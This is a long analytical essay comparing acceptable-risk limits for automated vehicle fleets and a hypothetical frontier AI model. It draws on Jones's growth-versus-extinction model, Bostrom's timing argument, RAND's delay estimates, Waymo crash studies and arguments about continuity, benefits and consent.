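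A neutral planner who counts future lives adds them to the total, so this argument doesn't require catastrophe aversion. If a version of Model B had a chance of about 1 in 27 million each year of killing everybody, its expected deaths would still be 300 a year, but it would also cost an expected 37,500 future lives a year. That would make it about 126 times as bad as Fleet A. Its yearly probability would have to fall to about 1 in 3.4 billion to match Fleet A.

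Model B gets no such increase, since its event leaves 57 million people alive in one country and nearly 8 billion elsewhere. Fleet A's victims would have had descendants too, just as Model B's would. A special limit based on Parfit's comparison therefore covers only models that could help cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

The comparison also rests on the claim that lives which never begin are a loss. Someone with a person-affecting view, on which only effects on existing people matter, would deny this because people who are never born aren't there to be deprived of anything. On this view, the second war is worse than the first only because it kills another 80 million people, and the extinction version of Model B is no worse than Fleet A.

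Discounting the future has a similar effect. At 1% a year, the trillion future births count as only about 10 billion, so extinction is a little more than twice as bad as its immediate deaths. At 0.1% a year, it is about 13 times as bad. The date of a life seems a poor reason to value it less. A better reason to discount is that something else may end humanity first. If other dangers together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, its expected future is only about a thousand years, and extinction by AI destroys correspondingly less.

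### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Future people could also benefit from AI, so a limit based on their losses has to count their benefits too. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a utilitarian planner should accept in return for faster growth and longer lives.

In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs. An American today values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. The planner should stop the AI when the multiple reaches ten, because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk.

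How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. (Jones writes it as γ, but it isn't the aversion exponent for deaths.) If η is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer, and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If η is 2, she stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, she never starts, because the ratio of growth to risk is then five and a year of life is already worth six.

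Jones acknowledges that these risk figures are invented. His second model avoids them by calculating the highest one-off risk of extinction the planner should accept when adopting AI. It counts future generations at a discount and includes the possibility that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
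|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only slightly, because the good that wealth can do for anyone is limited. Longer lives raise it much more because they are "in the same units" as the risk, as Jones puts it. Both are measured in years of life.

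If AI brings infinite consumption but no fall in the death rate, the acceptable risk is

1/(1 + (η − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (η − 1)g/r),

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is growth without AI, and r is the effective discount rate, which includes mortality. With η = 2, v = 6 and both g and r at 2%, this gives 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. If r falls to 0.1%, the result is 0.7%, and as r approaches zero the acceptable risk disappears. That agrees with Parfit, since extinction then puts an endless future at stake.

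In Jones's model, lowering the discount rate can reduce or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In the case with infinite consumption and η = 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk to 3.1% if death rates stay the same but raises it to 91.2% if AI halves them, because countless future generations would live longer too. In his simpler example, AI doubles everybody's lifespan, which also doubles the population alive at any time, so a planner who added up years of life without discounting would accept a 50% chance of extinction.

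That conclusion assumes that the alternative to the gamble is a world that never gets the longer lives. If medicine could achieve the same gain a century later without the gamble, a planner who cared equally about all generations would wait.

All the acceptable risks in the table are far above Model B's 1 in 10,000 a year. But they mark the point at which adopting AI becomes worse than never adopting it, so they aren't the limits a regulator should set. A regulator who could cheaply cut a 4% risk to 1% should do so, even though 4% is acceptable by this measure. Jones notes that his analysis leaves out safety spending and delay. He also notes that it treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would instinctively set lower limits.

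### The cost of delay

Delay is a third option, between adopting AI now and rejecting it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code used to calculate the best length of pause. In the corrected results, some pauses were worthwhile.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that long delays are usually a mistake for people now alive. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has some 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise a person's expected lifespan as long as

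(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%.

The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%, and if it added one year, about 2.4%. The formula also counts the thousandth extra year as much as the first, but this assumption matters less than one might expect. Somebody who valued her remaining life by the square root of its length in years would still break even at 83%.

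Bostrom then adds safety research to the model, which reduces the risk during a delay. The best delay is usually less than ten years, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe, while slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, much as in the two-period example. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice in the model is never to launch. In many cases he favours developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

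How much a year's delay must reduce the chance of extinction to be worthwhile depends on how many lives would be lost because of the delay and on whose lives count. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. The table shows the reduction that would save as many expected lives as a year's delay would lose, using the trillion future lives from the earlier illustration.

| Lives counted | If AI would prevent every death | If AI would prevent one death in ten |
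|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 1 in 130 | 1 in 1,300 |
| People now alive and a trillion future people | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause, even if neither cares whether deaths happen together or separately. Someone who counts only people alive today and expects AI to end ageing will reject a year's delay that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, while someone who also counts future people will easily accept it.

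Bostrom says in his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the analysis from the perspective of future generations, and that a final judgement would need it. The table suggests that this omission is large. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and that people would quote it to support acceleration. The reply defended the calculation as one part of a more complex view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

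The paper makes a strong case that delay leads to deaths, but it doesn't show that releasing any particular frontier model would prevent them. Delaying a model that writes software somewhat better than its predecessor by a year would cause far fewer than 62 million deaths. A regulator would need evidence of each model's medical benefits, just as she needs evidence of its risks.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

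If future lives count, tiny changes in the chance of extinction would outweigh every ordinary benefit and harm, yet nobody can estimate changes that small. If humanity's future might contain 10¹⁶ people, a 1 in 10 trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 1,000 lives, more than three times Fleet A's yearly deaths. Almost any decision might raise or lower the chance of extinction by that much. Banning a model, for example, might prevent a disaster or remove the tool that would have stopped a pandemic.

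A regulator could ignore probabilities below some level, provided she applied the cut-off to the combined risk from all releases rather than to each release separately. She could also require a specific route to extinction, with some evidence for its steps, before letting a risk of extinction influence her decision. She would still face hard judgements about engineered pathogens, but she could disregard dangers for which the only evidence is that nobody can rule them out.

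### A ban on any risk of extinction

Some people would say that no benefit justifies any chance of extinction, however small. This view conflicts with continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a slightly richer world, B is the present one and C is extinction. Continuity then implies that some chance of extinction is small enough to accept for the sake of being slightly richer.

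Defenders of continuity often reply that people regularly accept such gambles, for instance when they cross a busy street to get a bargain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that this shows only that taking the risk can be reasonable, and that refusing it might be reasonable too.

The philosopher Larry Temkin found a difficulty for anyone who refuses to risk losing everything for a small gain. He imagined a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls a dollar at a time to nothing. It seems obvious that a good enough chance of gaining a dollar can make up for a small risk of losing one. He argued that if this holds at every step, and two further principles are true, then a chance of one more dollar can also make up for some risk of losing everything. The first principle is transitivity, which means that if X is at least as good as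 Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The second is that replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good one doesn't change the gamble's value.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that Temkin's proof fails because it assumes that a gamble is worth its expected utility, which already implies continuity. They give a better proof. Take five outcomes, A to E, each slightly worse than the last. Suppose B is as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, C is as good as a gamble with the same odds of B and D, and D is as good as a gamble with the same odds of C and E. If we replace C in the first gamble with its equivalent gamble, and then do the same for D, we find that B is as good as a compound gamble in which the best possible result is A and the chance of ending with E is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000. In a longer series, the last outcome could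 be a disaster.

They think the step that seemed obvious is mistaken. Somewhere in the series, outcomes change from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, and a person might reasonably refuse any risk of crossing that line for a small gain. The line is vague, so no single step in the series looks like the exception, just as removing a single grain of sand doesn't stop a heap from being a heap.

This answer works better for extinction than for income. In a series of catastrophes that each kill one more person than the last, the survivors must at some point become unable to rebuild the population. Nobody may be able to say where that point is, but it is at least coherent to refuse to risk crossing it.

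A rule against any risk of extinction would be a bad rule for a regulator. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that refusing a risk may be reasonable in a single case but unreasonable as a general policy, because someone who always refuses can give up very large gains to avoid a total risk that stays tiny. Limits on frontier models are general policies. A world without frontier models also has some risk of extinction, from pandemics or war, so a rule against any such risk would forbid every option.

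If she instead chose whichever option has the lowest chance of extinction and used other benefits only to break ties, she would have to give up any benefit, however large, to lower that chance by even 1 in 10 trillion. If she valued humanity's survival at a trillion lives, the same reduction would be worth a tenth of a life, and she could weigh it against everything else.

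## Whether the vehicle standard is the anomaly

When two limits are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Suppose a planner has an aversion exponent of 1.2 and counts deaths separately for each accident, so she wants Model B's limit to be about a twentieth of Fleet A's. Both limits are now 300 expected deaths a year. She could make them consistent by cutting Model B's limit to 15, raising Fleet A's to 6,000, or changing both, for example to 60 and 1,200.

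Some looser limits for Fleet A would allow vehicles more deadly than human drivers. American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so human drivers would kill about 990 people in the three billion hours that Fleet A drives in a year. (Shladover's figures gave 830 fatal crashes, some of which would kill more than one person.) A limit of 6,000 would allow vehicles six times as deadly as the drivers they replace, which few critics of strict vehicle rules want. A planner who won't accept vehicles more deadly than human drivers can raise Fleet A's limit by a factor of 3.3 at most.

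### Lives lost by waiting

The argument for loosening the vehicle standard is that human drivers keep killing people while safer vehicles wait for approval. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, estimated the number of these deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated vehicles on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

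Their model, which they document in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the vehicles or how fast the vehicles will improve. The user supplies those assumptions, and the model calculates yearly deaths with and without automated vehicles. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most of them and in the long term in all of them. RAND describes one pair in detail:

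| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early vehicles save 520,000 more lives even though they start out much less safe. They have twenty extra years to replace human drivers, and they are about 90% safer by 2035 because their software improves with experience on the road.

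Waiting did about as well as deploying early only if vehicles could improve quickly without wide deployment, which *The Enemy of Good* calls implausible. Waymo's record makes such improvement more plausible, because the company has made a lot of progress with a small fleet, though only in the places where it operates. By the end of March 2026 its cars had driven about 220 million miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. They had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers in the same areas, according to company figures in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

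The amount of driving matters too. If vehicles that are 10% safer per mile lead people to travel 12% further, deaths rise slightly. And public anger could undo the benefit of an early start. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time, so the right standard is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.)

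Few current rules are as strict as the policies that Kalra and Groves criticise. Britain's standard is a careful and competent driver, and the United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle goes on the road, as Koopman and Widen explain. The EU's indicative death rate comes closest, at about 70% below the rate for human drivers in America, but manufacturers may use another metric. If European rules are delaying useful vehicles, the cap of 1,500 registrations per type may be a bigger cause than the indicative death rate.

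### How safe people want vehicles to be

Some members of the public want safer vehicles than regulators ask for. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu, which found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that a broadly acceptable level would be a hundred times as safe. For Fleet A, the tolerable level would mean about 200 to 250 deaths a year, and the broadly acceptable level about 10. The EU figure of 300 is higher than both.

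Catastrophe aversion can't explain this demand if people have ordinary crashes in mind, since most fatal crashes kill one or two people. A likelier reason is the wish for control, which raised the value Londoners put on safety in the Underground. It is reasonable for a passenger to give up control only in return for a large improvement in safety, and she can decline to ride until she gets it. But her reluctance is a poor reason to keep the vehicle off the road for everyone. A pedestrian controls neither human nor automated drivers and would be safer with any improvement that extended to pedestrians.

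Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes a similar complaint in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Families for Safe Streets, whose tenfold standard would allow Fleet A about 100 deaths a year, has an answer to the argument from delay. According to Changing Lanes, the group's proposal would let vehicles that are only two or four times as safe as human drivers operate in supervised pilot projects, and would apply the full standard only to large-scale commercial service. Developers could therefore gain experience before they met the full standard, but the pilots would save few lives directly because they would replace few human drivers.

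### What the crash records show

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

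The newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of their advantage over human-driven vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles. Compared with only the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

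The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a more modest result without relying on Waymo's own analysis. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only Waymo published the mileage needed for a comparison with human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, its rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

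The results differ widely between cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers. Nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That is a real benefit as long as empty cars don't add to traffic.

The study can show very little about deaths. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so even if it were no safer than human drivers, it had about a one in three chance of having none. Teoh and colleagues also caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, doesn't make a vehicle "safe".

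Waymo's record also doesn't transfer to other systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system passed on six of fourteen driving skills and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests were designed to expose weaknesses, so the crash rate in ordinary traffic may differ, but no sensible limit would allow both systems on public roads based on one company's results.

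Loosening the average limit would therefore do little for Waymo, which probably doesn't need the change. It would mainly help companies whose vehicles are somewhat safer than human drivers but much less safe than Waymo's. A good test of a standard is whether the systems that fail it would have saved lives. Changing Lanes suggests a weaker test, that some systems can meet the standard and others can't, but almost any standard would separate Waymo from Autoware.Universe.

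### What an average leaves out

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated vehicle should cause less harm overall than a human driver, but they don't think this is enough. They cite Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, yet people might reasonably reject it because it shifts harm from occupants to pedestrians. A European Commission ethics report they discuss goes further, saying that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total risk falls.

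Koopman and Widen make a similar point about negligence. A court doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills somebody just because he has driven well for forty years. They argue that a manufacturer whose software does the same should also be held liable, even if its fleet has halved the number of deaths.

Averages can also lead people to credit the wrong cause. In one example, a fleet has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The driving software is more dangerous than a human driver would be with the same brakes. The comparison also depends on the baseline. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, a difference as large as the safety margin that people in the survey found tolerable.

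Koopman and Widen's best point against Kalra and Groves is that deploying immature vehicles so that engineers can make later ones safer puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future road users. They call this ethically controversial, and they also object to testing prototypes in poor neighbourhoods, where the injured are likely to receive less compensation. The objection is weaker against vehicles that are already 10% safer than human drivers, as long as every group shares in the improvement.

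These are good reasons to attach conditions to the average, such as a ban on making any group worse off and full liability for negligent driving. They don't show that the average should be 300 deaths instead of 900. And they don't support a stricter limit for vehicles than for frontier models, because a model can also shift risk onto people who never use it.

### The break-even probability

The case for loosening depends heavily on Model B's invented probability. If the yearly chance of its event were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, Model B's expected deaths would be 3,000 a year. Fleet A would match that only at 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour (3,000 deaths ÷ 3 billion hours), about 3.0 times the American human rate for 2025.

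| Yearly chance of Model B's event | Expected deaths a year | Fleet A's matching rate per hour | Multiple of the US human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.03 |

The human rate changes over time. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the multiple in the second row to 3.4, though this estimate covers only one quarter. At the original death rate, an average speed of 40 miles an hour instead of 30 would lower the multiple to about 2.3.

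For a neutral planner, the break-even chance of catastrophe from Model B is about 1 in 3,000. If society tolerates a higher chance, she can't restore consistency by loosening the vehicle limit alone, because she would have to let vehicles kill more people than human drivers do. If the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 3,000, loosening the vehicle limit could work. Below 1 in 10,000, Fleet A at the EU figure is already more dangerous than Model B, so there is no leniency towards Model B for her to match.

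The break-even point depends heavily on the planner's attitude to catastrophe. With an exponent of 1.2, counting deaths by accident, it falls to about 1 in 60,000, and with an exponent of 0.8 it rises to about 1 in 150. The forecasting tournaments described earlier implied yearly chances between 1 in 50,000 and about 1 in 1,400 for a much larger catastrophe. That range includes the break-even point for a neutral planner, so the forecasts can't settle the question for such a planner.

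### Counting benefits

The EU's hourly rate allows a larger fleet to cause more deaths, which seems fair because hours of driving roughly track the benefit. Model B's limit is a chance per year that stays the same however useful the model is, so the two limits are hard to compare directly.

A planner can compare the two by dividing each one's expected deaths by its benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour in Fleet A is worth $10 more to people than the alternative, or $30 billion a year in total, and that Model B brings benefits of $300 billion a year. At the EU figure, Fleet A causes ten deaths per billion dollars of benefit. The same ratio would allow Model B 3,000 expected deaths, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of its event. A planner with an exponent of 1.2 would allow about 150, or a 1 in 20,000 chance. That is stricter than Fleet A's limit of 300 but ten times looser than the limit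 of 15 she would set if the benefits were equal.

Large gains from frontier AI could therefore justify a higher limit than vehicles have, and gains about twenty times as large would cancel the effect of that exponent. American regulators already consider a product's usefulness when they judge whether its risk is unreasonable, according to Koopman and Widen.

A ratio of this kind shows how much risk the benefits could justify, but it doesn't justify risk that the developer could cheaply remove. Suppose safeguards would cut Model B's yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 but would cost 5% of its benefits, or $15 billion. They would prevent 2,700 expected deaths, worth $21.6 billion at the $8 million per life used earlier. A neutral planner should require them even though Model B meets its limit without them. Only the benefits that would be lost by removing a risk can justify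 it, and for many models those may be a small part of the total.

### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

Dividing by total benefits treats society as one person who both bears the risk and receives the benefit. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, each of the 60 million inhabitants faces a 1 in 20,000 risk of death from Model B each year, a cost of about $400 at $8 million per life. If everybody shared the $300 billion equally, each would gain $5,000, and most might accept the risk. If a tenth of them received it all, the other 54 million would bear the same risk without any of the benefit.

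An automated vehicle can avoid this problem more easily because it replaces an existing danger. A pedestrian never agreed to share the street with Fleet A, but if it is less likely to hit her than the drivers it replaces, she has little reason to object. Model B mostly adds a new danger. It may also reduce others, for instance by helping to stop an outbreak, but someone would have to show that people who don't use it are safer or better off overall.

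Compensation also works less well for Model B. At $8 million per life, the operator of Fleet A would owe $2.4 billion a year for its 300 deaths, which a large company could pay or insure against. Model B's developer would owe $24 trillion for its event. No developer could pay that, so the prospect of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent the event. The American nuclear industry dealt with a similar problem through a compulsory fund shared by all its operators, as Changing Lanes explains, but no such fund could cover $24 trillion.

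In practice a legislature consents to risks on people's behalf, because if every person had to agree, one inhabitant could forbid all road traffic. The British Parliament must give this consent before anyone can authorise an automated vehicle. A parliament could do the same for frontier models, but if the harm crosses borders, many of those at risk had no vote, which is not a problem for vehicles. Even a planner who is neutral about catastrophe therefore has a reason to demand more of Model B than of Fleet A, though this reason doesn't translate into an exponent or any other number.

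### Which limit should change

Whether to tighten or loosen the frontier AI limit depends on two judgements, one about the vehicle limit and one about catastrophe. The table assumes equal benefits and starts with both limits at 300 expected deaths a year. The vehicle limit is "too strict" if it should be about 900, which is what a rule of 10% better than human drivers would give Fleet A. It is "too lax" if it should be about 100, as Families for Safe Streets would want. The exponents are 1.2 for catastrophe aversion and 0.8 for catastrophe acceptance, applied to the deaths in each accident.

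| The vehicle limit of 300 is | Under aversion | Under neutrality | Under acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Keep vehicles; tighten Model B to 15 | Keep both | Keep vehicles; loosen Model B to 6,000 |
| Too strict | Loosen vehicles to 900; tighten Model B to 45 | Loosen both to 900 | Loosen vehicles to 900; loosen Model B to 18,000 |
| Too lax | Tighten vehicles to 100; tighten Model B to 5 | Tighten both to 100 | Tighten vehicles to 100; loosen Model B to 2,000 |

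Model B's limit falls in every row of the first column, so an averse planner can tighten it without first deciding who is right about vehicles. This is also true for much weaker aversion. The vehicle limit can rise by a factor of 3.3 at most, so any exponent above about 1.08 is enough, or above about 1.15 if she counts yearly totals. Below that, whether to tighten Model B's limit could depend on who is right about vehicles, and under neutrality it depends entirely on that. Under the limits in the acceptance column, Model B could kill thousands of people a year on average, which is hard to take seriously as advice when the exponent comes from accidents with a handful of deaths.

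The middle row under aversion also shows that both rules can be wrong at once. It is therefore a mistake to take an over-strict vehicle rule as evidence that the frontier rule is acceptable, as the rival reading does. Both rules can be wrong even without aversion. Suppose the right limit is 900 for each, regulators hold Fleet A to 300, and nobody stops a developer from releasing a version of Model B with a 1 in 1,000 chance of its event. A neutral planner would then raise Fleet A's limit to 900 and cut Model B's figure from 3,000 to 900.

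Differences in cost can have the same effect. If the last improvements to Fleet A cost $50 million per death avoided, and safeguards on Model B cost $1 million per expected death avoided, then $1 billion would save 20 lives if spent on Fleet A and an expected 1,000 if spent on Model B. Moving that money from Fleet A to Model B would therefore save an expected 980 more lives. But carmakers and AI developers have separate budgets and different regulators, so loosening the vehicle rule would not fund safeguards on Model B unless someone also required the developer to buy them.
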